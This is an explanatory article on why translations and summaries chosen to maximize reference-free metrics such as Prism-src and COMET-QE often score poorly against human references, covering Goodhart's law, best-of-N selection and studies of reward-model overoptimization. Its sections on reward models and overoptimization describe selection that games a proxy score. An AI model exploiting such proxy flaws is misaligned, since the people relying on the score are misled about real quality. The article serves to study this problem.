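# Why translations and summaries that maximize reference-free metrics often score poorly against references

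## How translations and summaries are scored, with and without references

An automatic evaluation metric is a program that estimates the quality of a machine-written text as a number. Researchers in machine translation and summarization rely on these metrics because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. The older and more common kind compares the text with a *reference*, which is a model translation or summary, usually written by a person. A newer kind scores the text using only the input, without a reference. When developers use a reference-free metric to pick the best of several outputs or to train a system, the resulting texts score very well on that metric but often score average or below on metrics that use a reference.

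A German sentence shows the problem. The *source*, or input text, is *Doch er ist nicht krank, er hat nur einen mächtigen Kater*. *Kater* can mean "tomcat" or "hangover", and the human translator wrote "But he is not ill, he only has quite a hangover." In *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) generated a second translation by optimizing Prism-src, a reference-free metric that scores a translation by the average log-probability a translation model assigns to it. The result was "But he is not sick, he has only one powerful cat." This translation scores −0.4 on Prism-src, where higher is better, and the human one scores −1.6. Their other example is the idiom *mit Mann und Maus*, which means "with all means available". The optimized translation has "with man and mouse" and scores −0.4, against −4.8 for the human translation.

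### Comparing a text with a reference

*Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) uses "reference" for any text that can count as correct, for instance because a person wrote or checked it. At WMT, the yearly machine translation conference whose competitions supply much of the data in this field, professional translators write the references without starting from machine output.

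Here, *x* is the source, *y* is the *candidate* (the output being scored) and *r* is the reference. A reference-based metric is a function M(*x*, *y*, *r*), though many such metrics ignore *x*. A reference-free metric is a function M(*x*, *y*).

The simplest reference-based metrics count shared words. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) uses the example reference "people like foreign cars", which contains three bigrams, or pairs of neighbouring words: "people like", "like foreign" and "foreign cars". The candidate "people like visiting places abroad" has four bigrams, of which only "people like" occurs in the reference. Its bigram precision, the share of its own bigrams that match, is 1/4, and its bigram recall, the share of the reference's bigrams that it matches, is 1/3. The candidate "consumers prefer imported cars" means nearly the same as the reference but shares no bigram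 with it, so it scores zero on both.

BLEU, the most widely used translation metric for many years, is based on precision. It usually combines the precision for single words, pairs, triples and runs of four using a geometric mean, and it lowers the score of candidates that are too short. ROUGE, the usual choice for summaries, is based on recall, and ROUGE-2 is the version that counts bigrams. A related metric, chrF, counts runs of characters instead of words. These are all *lexical metrics*. Their main weakness, as in the example of the imported cars, is that a good paraphrase can score worse than a wrong sentence that contains the right words.

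BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. The language model BERT turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector that depends on the surrounding sentence, so "foreign" and "imported" can end up close together. For every token of the reference, the metric takes the cosine similarity to the most similar token of the candidate, and averages these values to get a recall:

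R = (1/*m*) Σᵢ maxⱼ (**r**ᵢ · **c**ⱼ)

Here *m* is the number of reference tokens, and **r**ᵢ and **c**ⱼ are the token vectors, scaled to length one. The same calculation over the candidate's tokens gives a precision, and the final score combines the two. The score uses no human ratings.

Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) built BLEURT by training BERT to predict human ratings from the reference and the candidate together. Because rated examples are scarce, they first trained the model on about 6.5 million synthetic sentence pairs, made by altering 1.8 million segments from Wikipedia. They used a language model to fill in blanked-out words, translated sentences into another language and back, and deleted words at random. They trained the model to predict BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, among other signals, on these pairs before training it on human ratings. On WMT's 2017 translations into English,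 the average correlation with human ratings was 0.475 for sentence-level BLEU, 0.768 for the better version of BERTScore and 0.818 for BLEURT.

### Doing without the reference

Reference-free metrics estimate quality without comparing the text to a reference. Prism-src uses the probability that a translation model assigns to the candidate translation given the source. COMET-QE is a neural network that predicts human ratings from the source and the candidate translation. QuestEval, for summaries, generates questions from the document and from the summary and checks whether each text answers the questions drawn from the other. Since about 2023, researchers have also prompted large language models to grade texts.

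In translation, scoring without references has an older name, *quality estimation* (QE). Deutsch and his co-authors want everyone to keep using it because the original purpose was to flag translations that need a human editor, and they think "reference-free metric" suggests a replacement for BLEU.

The case for reference-free metrics is mostly practical. References cost money, and many tasks call for several per input because, as Ito and colleagues point out, people can express the same information in many equally good ways. In live use there is no reference, so a translation service that warns users about doubtful sentences has only the source sentence and its own output to go on. Even well-organized evaluations can lack references. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the task had no references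 for English to Italian, and that those for English to Maasai were not ready when the evaluation began.

Reference-based metrics score a candidate by its similarity to the reference, even where the reference contains mistakes or odd choices, so a candidate that improves on the reference loses points for being different. Metrics that compare the candidate only with the source avoid this particular fault.

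### How researchers judge a metric

Researchers trust a metric to the extent that its scores agree with human ratings, and they measure this agreement at two levels. For *system-level* correlation, they compare each translation system's average score over a whole test set with its average human rating. For *segment-level* correlation, they compare scores and ratings on single segments, which are sentences or short paragraphs. Averaging cancels much of the error in individual scores, so a metric can rank systems well and still be poor at judging which of two translations of a sentence is better.

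In the 2025 WMT results, Lavie and colleagues measured how often each metric ordered a pair of systems, or a pair of translations of the same segment, the same way human raters did, adjusting for statistical uncertainty and ties. Across the 14 language pairs with references, GPT-4.1, which graded the translations without seeing a reference, had the highest system-level agreement of all entrants, at 0.849. Its segment-level agreement was 0.489, below the 0.554 of chrF, which only counts character sequences. The segment-level figure is the relevant one for picking the best of several candidate translations of one source.

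The human ratings come mostly from two protocols, of which Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is the more thorough. In the version that *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) sets out, professional translators read the whole document and mark up to five errors in each segment. They label each error with a severity and a category, such as accuracy, fluency or terminology. A major error adds 5 points and a minor one adds 1, except that minor punctuation errors add 0.1 and a segment too garbled to annotate scores 25. Lower is better, and a translation with one major mistranslation and two minor awkward phrases would score 7. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between a stable ranking of systems and the ability to tell systems apart.

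Human rankings depend heavily on who does the rating. For Chinese to English, WMT's crowd workers ranked a professional human translation last of the nine translations they rated. Under MQM, the same translation came second of ten, behind only the other human one. Freitag and colleagues also found that most automatic metrics of the time agreed with the MQM ranking better than the crowd workers did. Human references varied in quality too, with the three human translations of the English to German test set averaging 0.75, 0.91 and 1.41 error points per segment. All three beat every machine system, but the third would give a metric a noticeably worse reference than the first.

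Error Span Annotation (ESA) is the cheaper protocol, and WMT used it for 14 of its 16 language pairs in 2025. The annotator marks major and minor errors without sorting them into categories, then scores the whole segment from 0 to 100. Marking errors first is meant to make annotators score more carefully. For example, when a German translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension" used the verb for entering data, one annotator marked the verb and gave the sentence 70. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) tested the protocol on 13 English to German translations, one of them human, using bilingual speakers and translators instead of MQM specialists. ESA ranked 94.9% of system pairs in the same order as WMT's expert MQM ratings, the same share as a new round of MQM.

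In both protocols, annotators normally score one translation at a time. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) instead showed annotators several translations of the same document side by side. They reported less noise and shorter annotation times on the output of 12 models translating English into Japanese.

These correlations describe only the texts that were sampled. Studies usually take whatever outputs the translation or summarization systems produced, rate them, and then compute the metric, without having used it to select the outputs. A high correlation therefore means that among ordinary outputs, those with better scores tend to be better. It doesn't show whether the highest-scoring possible texts are good, because such texts may be rare or absent in the sample. A metric could have a correlation of 0.9 with human ratings and still give top marks to a few kinds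 of bad translation, which a search for high scores would find.

At WMT this condition no longer fully holds, because some of the competing systems now optimize metrics themselves. Lavie and colleagues analyzed systems that "hill-climb" metrics, computing system-level agreement first on all translation systems and then on a selected group. Agreement rose from 0.709 to 0.770 for COMET-22, a neural metric trained on human ratings, but barely changed for chrF (0.789 and 0.786). This is roughly what one would expect if optimized systems had been distorting COMET-22's ranking, though any change in the set of systems can move these numbers.

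### How a system picks its output

Translation and summarization systems generate text one token at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a *decoding* method turns those probabilities into a text.

*Greedy decoding* takes the most probable token at every step. It is fast and is the usual baseline, but a probable first word can lead to a sentence that is improbable as a whole. *Beam search* reduces this risk by keeping the *k* most probable partial texts at each step and extending all of them, so it also produces a list of *k* finished candidates. *Sampling* draws each token at random according to its probability, so repeated runs give different texts, which is useful for building a varied set of candidates.

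The other two methods start from such a set of candidates. *QE reranking*, also called QE decoding, scores each candidate with a reference-free metric and keeps the one with the highest score. *Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding* uses a reference-based metric, the *utility metric*, and lets the candidates stand in for the missing reference. It compares each candidate with all the others and keeps the one with the best average:

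choose the *y* that maximizes (1/*n*) Σ u(*y*, *y*′), summed over the *n* other candidates *y*′

A text used as a reference in this way is called a *pseudo-reference*. The reasoning behind MBR decoding is that the model's candidates together give some idea of what a human translator might have written, so a text close to most of them is a safe choice.

Suppose a system produces three candidates for the second half of the hangover sentence, *er hat nur einen mächtigen Kater*. The reference-free scores in the table are invented to resemble those from Prism-src. The utility metric is word overlap, calculated as twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two sentences.

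| Candidate | Reference-free score | Overlap with the other two | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| he only has a bad hangover | −1.5 | 0.91, 0.67 | 0.79 |
| he only has a hangover | −1.2 | 0.91, 0.73 | 0.82 |
| he only has a powerful cat | −0.4 | 0.67, 0.73 | 0.70 |

QE reranking picks the translation with the cat. MBR decoding picks "he only has a hangover", because two of the three candidates mention a hangover and the plainest wording overlaps most with the others. This translation omits the word *mächtigen* ("mighty"). MBR decoding doesn't use any independent knowledge of German, so it would probably have picked a cat too if two of the three candidates had contained one.

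By 2025, QE reranking and MBR decoding were common enough that the organizers of WMT warned about them when releasing that year's preliminary rankings of translation systems, which were based on automatic metrics. Kocmi and colleagues (2025) said that the rankings might be biased toward systems that use either method, and that the later human evaluation would replace these rankings.

This worry is an instance of Goodhart's law. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it to control the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law the wording most people now quote, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Here the regularity is the correlation between a metric and human ratings on unselected outputs, and QE reranking is one way of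 relying on it.

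## Why a metric that needs no reference can be maximized directly

QE reranking is possible because a reference-free metric needs only the source and a candidate, and a translation system has both. Deutsch and colleagues build a formal argument on this. They describe a text-generation model as a scoring function combined with a search. The scoring function θ(*x*, *y*) assigns a number to every pair of a source *x* and a possible output *y*, and the search looks for the output with the highest number:

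*f*(*x*) = argmax over *y* of θ(*x*, *y*)

"Argmax" means the *y* for which the value is largest. In a typical translation system, θ is the probability that a neural network assigns to the translation, and the search is beam search. A reference-free metric M(*x*, *y*) also assigns a number to every pair of source and output, so a developer can run a search on it in the same way:

*g*(*x*) = argmax over *y* of M(*x*, *y*)

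The metric and the search together are then a translation system. No other system can score higher on that metric, because *g*(*x*) is by definition the output with the highest score. The equivalence is literal for Prism-src, whose score comes from a translation model. COMET-QE and QuestEval also fit the definition, although nobody designed them to write text. Any other function of *x* and *y* fits it too. For example, a metric that gave higher scores to shorter texts would be a generation model whose best output is the empty text.

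A system can't directly maximize a reference-based metric M(*x*, *y*, *r*) in this way, because it doesn't have *r* when it translates. It can only estimate how a candidate would score against the references a human might write, as MBR decoding does with its pseudo-references. Deutsch and colleagues point out that this only approximates the reference-based score, whereas a system can compute a reference-free score exactly before it outputs anything. In the hangover example, a developer can run Prism-src to score the translation with "cat", but can't compute whether a hidden reference says "cat" or "hangover".

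Finding the true maximum is usually infeasible. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁸⁹ possible texts of 20 tokens, and a practical search covers only a tiny fraction of them. But the argument still holds if a search that uses little compute can find texts with very high scores.

Deutsch and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't use reference-free metrics to measure progress in translation or summarization. Under such a metric, the best system is already known: it outputs whatever text the metric scores highest. Researchers could then improve scores by getting better at searching for that text. Deutsch and colleagues would still report these metrics as descriptive statistics, as with perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model and roughly indicates fluency. Perplexity is worth reporting, but if systems were ranked by it, the language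 model used to compute it would come first.

### A perfect judge has a best output too

The equivalence shows that a system can maximize a reference-free metric, but not that the result will be bad. If a flawless bilingual judge scored each candidate after reading it and the source, those scores would also be a function of *x* and *y*, so they would also have an argmax. A system that found it would produce the best possible translation, better than any human one.

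Most human evaluation is reference-free. In the MQM study by Freitag and colleagues, annotators saw each translated segment with its source. Their scores depend only on the source and the candidate, so MQM is a reference-free metric by the definition above. If being reference-free disqualified a metric, it would also disqualify the human ratings that researchers use to validate BLEURT and other reference-based metrics.

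Deutsch and colleagues accept part of this when they write that the quality of the metric limits the quality of the resulting system. They also claim, more strongly, that the metrics are biased against better outputs, including human ones. That claim depends on the errors of particular metrics, so it needs evidence from Prism-src, COMET-QE and QuestEval.

A reference-free metric that scored every possible text correctly could be used as a perfect translator, given enough computing time to search for the highest-scoring text. Nobody has a perfect translator, so every existing reference-free metric probably scores some texts incorrectly. But judging a translation is often easier than writing one, so an imperfect metric can still improve a system's output. Whether it does depends on how its errors are distributed among the candidates.

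### When the errors are random noise

Suppose a system uses QE reranking to choose among *N* candidates for one source, a case of what is more generally called best-of-*N* selection. Let *Q* be the true quality of a candidate and *S* its score, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among the candidates the system might produce for this source. If *Q* and *S* are jointly normal with correlation ρ, a candidate with score *s* has an expected quality of ρ*s*. It follows that

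expected quality of the chosen candidate = ρ × (expected maximum of *N* standard normal draws)

The expected maximum is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. With ρ = 0.5, picking the highest-scoring of 100 candidates therefore gains about 1.25 standard deviations of quality over picking one at random, compared with 2.51 for a perfect metric.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a version of this result that shows where the rest of the score comes from. If the score is true quality plus independent normal noise with mean zero, then

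E[quality | score = *s*] = μ + (*s* − μ) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

where μ is the average quality. A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to noise with three times the variance of quality. The best of 100 candidates then scores about 5 points above average, where a point is one standard deviation of quality. It is 1.25 points better on average, and the other 3.75 points are luck.

Noise of this kind makes the selected text's score overstate its quality and shrinks the gain from selection, but adding candidates never makes the expected result worse. Each additional candidate helps less, however. At ρ = 0.5, going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the gain only from 1.25 to about 1.93 standard deviations of quality. If the candidates are near-copies of one another, even that gain is small, because their quality barely varies.

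These results depend on normally distributed noise, under which very large errors are extremely rare. Such errors are much more common under *heavy-tailed* distributions such as power laws, so an extreme score usually comes from one enormous error and carries almost no information about quality. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study the expected quality of texts that score above a threshold when the error is independent of quality. If the error has much heavier tails than quality does, expected quality falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises. If the error has light tails and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit.

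*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) derives the matching results for best-of-*N* selection when quality has a maximum. With normal errors, expected quality keeps rising towards the maximum as *N* grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails are somewhat heavier, it levels off below the maximum. With heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the average of a random pick.

If a metric's error adds to quality and is independent of it, a better text is always at least as likely to win as a worse one, so selection does no worse than a random pick even when the error is heavy-tailed. Selection can do worse than chance only if the errors favour bad texts. Gui and colleagues show that normally distributed errors can do this if their variance is largest for low-quality texts. In one of their simulations, quality fell by 1.9 between its peak and *N* = 512, on a scale from about −1.7 to 1.7, and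 ended below the level of random selection.

### When a few bad texts get the top scores

A simple example shows how selection can backfire. Keep the metric with ρ = 0.5, but let each candidate have a 1% chance of being defective. Defective candidates have a quality of −3, and the metric wrongly scores them above all others. The chance that none of *N* candidates is defective is 0.99ᴺ. In that case selection gains as much as before, and otherwise it picks a defective text:

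expected quality = 0.99ᴺ × 0.5 × (expected maximum) − 3 × (1 − 0.99ᴺ)

| Candidates (*N*) | Expected quality, noise only | Chance of picking a defective text | Expected quality with 1% defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1% | −0.03 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 2% | 0.22 |
| 7 | 0.68 | 7% | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 10% | 0.41 |
| 30 | 1.02 | 26% | −0.03 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 63% | −1.44 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | almost 100% | −3.00 |

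Selection works best with seven candidates. With 30 it is no better than a random pick, and with 100 it is much worse. The average metric score in the table rises with each increase in the number of candidates, so a developer who watched only the metric would see steady improvement.

A correlation study on ordinary outputs would hardly reveal the problem. The rank correlation between score and quality, which compares only the two orderings, is 0.48 without the defective texts and about 0.44 with them.

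Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this point. If two metrics differ only in the quality of the texts in the top fraction δ of scores, their best-of-*N* results differ by at most *N* × δ times the range of quality. A fault in the top 1% of scores therefore has little effect with a handful of candidates, but it can dominate the result as *N* approaches 100. At *N* = 64, about half of the chosen texts come from the top 1% of scores.

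The same paper examined 13 reward models, which are neural networks that score the answers of language models, for such faults. The tests used five sets of tasks, including mathematics, general knowledge and programming, with 32 answers to each question. In 6 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task set, all involving programming, the top-scoring eighth of the answers was worse than average. Only one combination showed a clear rise and then a fall. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, the share of correct programs peaked at *N* = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at *N* = 32.

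Kwa and colleagues also found little sign of heavy tails. They had the reward model Starling 7B score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, and the scores were approximately normal. They take this as a hint that the errors have light tails too, but add that in practice errors don't seem to be independent of quality.

Both results suggest that reversals are uncommon when *N* is small. Neither study tested translation metrics, and a pool of 32 answers is too small to rule out a fault in the top 1% of scores. For translation, the clearest examples of broken outputs with excellent scores come from experiments that trained a model to maximize the metric.

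### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants of the law, and the two worked cases correspond to two of them. In the *regressional* variant, the metric equals the goal plus normally distributed noise. High scores are partly due to favorable noise, so high scorers do less well on the goal than their scores suggest, but still better than average. This happens with every inexact metric.

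In the *extremal* variant, selection leads to a region where the usual relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. First, the relationship may really be different there, as with a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the gauge can withstand. The example with defective candidates is of this type, because above a certain point a higher score no longer indicates a better text. Second, the metric may have been learned from a limited range of cases and be a poor approximation outside that range. A neural metric trained on human ratings of ordinary translations could fail in this way on unusual ones.

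The remaining variants are *causal*, in which an intervention changes the link between metric and goal, and *adversarial*, in which other people or programs with their own aims exploit the metric. Neither is needed to explain what happens when a program picks from a fixed list of candidates.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional and extremal variants of Goodhart's law to interpolation and extrapolation, and suggests Bayesian reasoning as the remedy for the regressional one. For translations and summaries, this means shrinking each score towards the average, as Gao's formula does. The shrunken scores estimate quality more accurately, but if they all shrink by the same factor, the same candidate still ranks first. In the extremal case the choice itself is wrong, and a developer would have to consider fewer candidates or exclude the suspicious ones.

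Gao and colleagues tried to measure both effects. They let one large reward model stand in for human judgment and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then generated *n* answers to each prompt, kept the one that a small model scored highest, and checked its score from the large model. That score first rose with *n* and later fell, following the formula

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* = √(ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*)

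Here *d* measures how far selection moves the output away from ordinary sampling, and is about 1.9 for *n* = 100. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and the curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β). The paper fitted the curve on up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and the curve also predicted the results for up to 60,000. The paper connects α with the regressional effect. It attributes β, which produces the decline, mostly to the extremal effect, because normally distributed noise alone can't produce a decline. It acknowledges that heavy-tailed error could, so the curve alone doesn't establish the cause.

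El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, instead distinguish two forms of the law by outcome, *weak* when further optimization is useless and *strong* when it does harm. They examine the correlation between metric and goal among only the top scorers. With normal noise, this correlation falls to zero extremely slowly as selection tightens. With power-law noise that has heavier tails than the goal, it can turn negative. Their rule of thumb for such noise is that even with an overall correlation of 0.9, keeping less than the top 49% can be counterproductive.

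### The correlation among candidates for one source

In the formulas above, ρ is the correlation among candidates for a single source, because the metric is used to choose between those candidates. Published correlations often measure something else.

System-level correlations can be far higher than ρ because averaging over segments reduces noise. For the metric with ρ = 0.5, the noise has three times the variance of quality. Averaging over 1,000 segments reduces the noise variance from 3 to 0.003. If the systems' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.2, the system-level correlation is 0.2/√(0.04 + 0.003), or about 0.96. A metric could therefore rank systems almost perfectly and still capture only half of the possible gain in reranking. Faults that affect all systems equally also cancel out when researchers compare averages, but a search can still exploit them.

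Real metrics show the same gap. For translation into English, *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) cites correlations for BLEU above 0.9 at system level and below 0.5 at segment level. The system-level correlation also depends on which systems are compared. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) describes WMT results in which leading metrics had correlations as high as 0.9 across a large group of systems, but some correlations were negative among the best four systems.

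Segment-level figures can mislead as well, because there are several ways to compute them. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag define these in *Ties Matter* (2023). Let *h*ᵢⱼ and *m*ᵢⱼ be the human and metric scores for system *i*'s translation of source *j*. One method pools all the pairs of scores and computes a single correlation. Another computes a separate correlation for each of the *J* sources and averages them:

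(1/*J*) Σⱼ Corr(*h*ᵢⱼ, *m*ᵢⱼ over all systems *i*)

Reranking chooses between translations of the same source sentence, and only the figure computed separately for each source measures how well a metric supports that choice. The pooled figure also rises when a metric gives lower scores to translations of sources that are hard to translate, which doesn't help in choosing between two translations of one sentence.

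Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, demonstrate this with an extreme case, a metric that scores translations using only the source. It gives every translation of a sentence the same score, so it is useless for reranking, and its correlation with human ratings within a source was zero. Its pooled correlation on WMT's 2024 English to German data was still 0.26, higher than BLEU's 0.15 and the 0.23 of CometKiwi, a reference-free neural metric.

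The drop is smaller for useful metrics but still matters. In *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) measured a correlation of 0.68 pooled and 0.47 within a source for the reference-free metric MetricX-23-QE. As a rough guide, the formula implies that the best of 100 candidates would gain 1.7 standard deviations with the pooled correlation and 1.2 with the within-source correlation.

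A correlation within a source is still an average over all the candidates, most of which reranking would never pick. But it can be a useful warning sign. Gui and colleagues tried to predict for which reward models and tasks a limit on *N* would help, and ordinary ranking accuracy did about as well as their own measure, which uses only the top scores.

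## Searching for the translation that scores highest

To test their argument, Deutsch and colleagues searched for the translations that score highest on Prism-src and COMET-QE, and compared them with the output of the systems that competed at WMT in 2019. CometKiwi, MetricX-QE and prompted language models have since largely replaced both metrics. GEMBA-MQM, for example, prompts GPT-4 to identify the problems in a translation, according to Intento's *New reference-based metrics for MT evaluation*.

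### How Prism-src and COMET-QE compute a score

Thompson and Post (2020) introduced Prism-src in *Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation in Many Languages via Zero-Shot Paraphrasing*. They trained one neural network, with about 745 million parameters, to translate between 39 languages. The training data was 99.8 million sentence pairs, mostly from Wikipedia, news sites, the European Parliament and the United Nations, and included no human ratings.

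To score a translation, the program gives the network the source and steps through the translation token by token. At each step it records the probability that the network assigns to the token that actually comes next. The score is the average of the logarithms:

Prism-src(*x*, *y*) = (1/|*y*|) Σₜ log p(*y*ₜ | *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁, *x*)

Here |*y*| is the number of tokens in the translation. The highest possible score is 0, which requires every token to have probability 1. With natural logarithms, a score of −0.4 corresponds to a typical token probability (the geometric mean) of 67%, −1.6 to 20% and −4.8 to 0.8%.

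The same network can also score a translation against a reference, and this version agreed with human ratings significantly better than Prism-src in every language pair except German to Czech. The competing systems in that pair had trained without any translated sentence pairs, and it was the only pair in which Prism's network translated better than the best competitor, by 21.8 BLEU to 20.1. Thompson and Post infer that the network needs a reference mainly to judge translations that are better than its own.

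Unlike Prism-src, COMET-QE is trained on human ratings. Rei, Stewart and colleagues made the first version by removing the reference from the input of COMET, a reference-based metric, and described it in *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020). *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) reports that it won the 2020 WMT contest for reference-free metrics.

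Rei, Farinha and colleagues (2021), in *Are References Really Needed?*, describe the next version in more detail. A multilingual language model, XLM-RoBERTa, encodes the source and the candidate separately, as vectors **s** and **h**. The program then joins the two vectors with their element-by-element product and absolute difference:

[**h**; **s**; **h** ⊙ **s**; |**h** − **s**|]

A small network, the regressor, turns this list of numbers into a score, and training adjusts the model so the score comes close to the human rating. Most of the ratings were *direct assessments*, in which a rater gives a translation a number from 0 to 100 and the organizers correct for differences between strict and lenient raters. The training set had about 795,000 of these, from WMT competitions between 2015 and 2020. For one version, the developers continued training on MQM scores for about 27,000 segments.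 On held-out translations, that version had an average segment-level correlation of 0.595 with MQM, almost the same as the 0.602 of its reference-based counterpart.

### Two ways to search

The WMT 2019 data covers 18 language pairs, most with 10 to 20 systems, and includes a human reference for every source. Prism-src is easy to optimize because it scores translations token by token, so beam search can look for a high-scoring translation while generating it. This amounts to translating the test set with Prism's own network. Deutsch and colleagues report this *direct optimization* for 16 pairs, leaving out the two with Gujarati, which is missing from the network's training data.

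COMET-QE can only score a finished translation, so it can't guide beam search in this way. Deutsch and colleagues instead used it for QE reranking, and they also reranked the same candidates by Prism-src. The candidates came from beam search with the system in Ng, Yee and colleagues (2019), *Facebook FAIR's WMT19 News Translation Task Submission*, which translates between English and German and between English and Russian. WMT's human evaluation had ranked that system first in all four directions.

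Every search produced the highest score of any system on the metric it optimized, often by a large margin. Direct optimization also raised Prism-src scores more than reranking did. In the four directions where both were possible, the best scores in the plots were about −0.4 for direct optimization and between −0.5 and −0.6 for reranking. Reranking can only choose from a fixed list of another system's candidates, which limits how far the score can rise.

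### The best translation under Prism-src

By BLEURT score, the directly optimized translations were only as good as an average system's. BLEU scores that Thompson and Post published two years earlier had already suggested this result. They had translated the 2019 test sets with Prism's network to see how well it translated, and their table lists its scores beside those of the best competing system and of Facebook's submission, as reported by Ng and colleagues.

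| Direction | Best WMT19 system (BLEU) | Facebook's submission (BLEU) | Prism's network (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 42.8 | 40.8 | 35.5 |
| English to German | 44.9 | 42.7 | 38.1 |
| Russian to English | 40.1 | 40.0 | 36.1 |
| English to Russian | 36.3 | 36.3 | 28.1 |

The network trails the best system by 4 to 8 points in these directions, and by 19 points from Chinese to English. Maximizing Prism-src means reproducing this network's translations as closely as possible, so a better search can't make up for the network's weaknesses at translation.

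For example, the optimized translation of *Und mit Mann und Maus gegen Mainz verteidigt* renders the idiom *mit Mann und Maus* literally, as "And defended with man and mouse against Mainz." Each English word corresponds to a German one, so a network that doesn't recognize the idiom can predict each of them easily. The human translator wrote "And threw everything they had into our defense," which has a typical token probability about 80 times lower. The error is systematic, because the literal reading would get a high score however many candidates the search considered.

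The example somewhat exaggerates the metric's fault, though. The human version leaves out Mainz and adds "our", so part of its low score reflects a loose translation. "And defended against Mainz with everything they had" would have been a fairer comparison. Deutsch and colleagues chose this sentence and the one with the hangover as illustrations, and don't count how often such errors occur.

A model that produces mediocre translations can still be useful for evaluating other systems. In *Assessing Reference-Free Peer Evaluation for Machine Translation* (2021), Agrawal, Foster and colleagues trained a larger version of Prism's network, with 1.8 billion parameters. Its own translations ranked around the median of the WMT19 systems by BLEU for most language pairs. Used as a metric on the 885 pairs of systems that differed significantly in human ratings, it ranked 88% correctly with a significant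 difference in scores, compared with 87% for BLEU. It also ranked more pairs incorrectly, 61 against 37, because it gave fewer pairs scores that did not differ significantly.

These results answer an objection to reference-free metrics, that anyone with a model good enough to evaluate translations should use it to translate. Agrawal and colleagues reply that a model may rank two translations correctly even if its own translation would be worse than both. But the model is useful as a metric only if nobody optimizes translations for its score. If a team had entered the output of Prism's network at WMT, Prism-src would have ranked it first, even though it was an average system.

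The quality of the highest-scoring translation also depends on the translation model inside the metric. For English to German, Agrawal and colleagues replaced the multilingual network with a model similar to the winner of the 2019 competition. This raised the metric's correlation with human ratings of whole systems from 0.730 to 0.913, above BLEU's 0.806. Searching for the new model's most probable translation would be the same as running a strong translation system. The average BLEURT rank therefore reflects Prism's network and doesn't show that every reference-free metric gives its highest score to a mediocre translation.

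### The best candidates under COMET-QE

For German to English, the best WMT19 submission had a COMET-QE score of 0.347, and the reranked translations reached 0.478. Deutsch and colleagues call this a 38% improvement, but the percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. Comparing the gain with the range of submitted systems is more informative. Their plotted scores start at about 0.2, so the gain of 0.131 is roughly as large as the gap between the lowest and highest submissions.

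Nearly all of this gain must come from the selection method. Facebook's submission used essentially the same translation models but chose its output differently. It was among the WMT19 systems, so it scored at most 0.347.

It is less clear how well the selected translations scored against references. Deutsch and colleagues write that their optimized outputs, which include summaries, "are often of average quality or worse" under reference-based metrics. Their comparison to an average system under BLEURT covers only Prism-src, and they give no separate rank for COMET-QE.

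In the plots in Deutsch and colleagues, the BLEU axis for each of the four translation directions covers the same range whether the plot includes the COMET-QE selections, the reranked Prism-src selections or the directly optimized translations. If the axes are fitted to the data, as they seem to be, the COMET-QE selections probably had neither the highest nor the lowest BLEU score in any direction, although COMET-QE ranked them first in all four.

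For English to Russian, Facebook's submission already matched the best system's BLEU score, so COMET-QE apparently did no better there than Facebook's own selection method and may have done worse. In the other three directions, a selection could rank below the top system and still improve on Facebook's submission.

An average rank would also mean something different here than it does for Prism-src, because the candidates came from a system that raters had ranked first, and even a random choice among them should have given fairly good translations. If the selections were only average by BLEU or BLEURT, then by those metrics selecting with COMET-QE would have given worse translations than selecting by the system's own probabilities. If they ranked near the top, that would be mostly due to Facebook's system. Separating COMET-QE's effect from the system's would require comparing each selection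 with the most probable candidate on the same list, but Deutsch and colleagues compare the selections with the WMT19 submissions.

Facebook's own method is a useful counterexample, because it too reranked candidates without a reference. Ng and colleagues generated 50 candidates for each source and chose between them mainly by the following score, with an adjustment for length:

log P(*y* | *x*) + λ₁ log P(*x* | *y*) + λ₂ log P(*y*)

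The first term is the probability of the candidate translation given the source. The second comes from a model that translates in the opposite direction, and it is low if the source would be hard to recover from the candidate. The third comes from a language model and measures how natural the candidate is in the target language. The score requires only *x* and *y*, so it is a reference-free metric by the definition used here.

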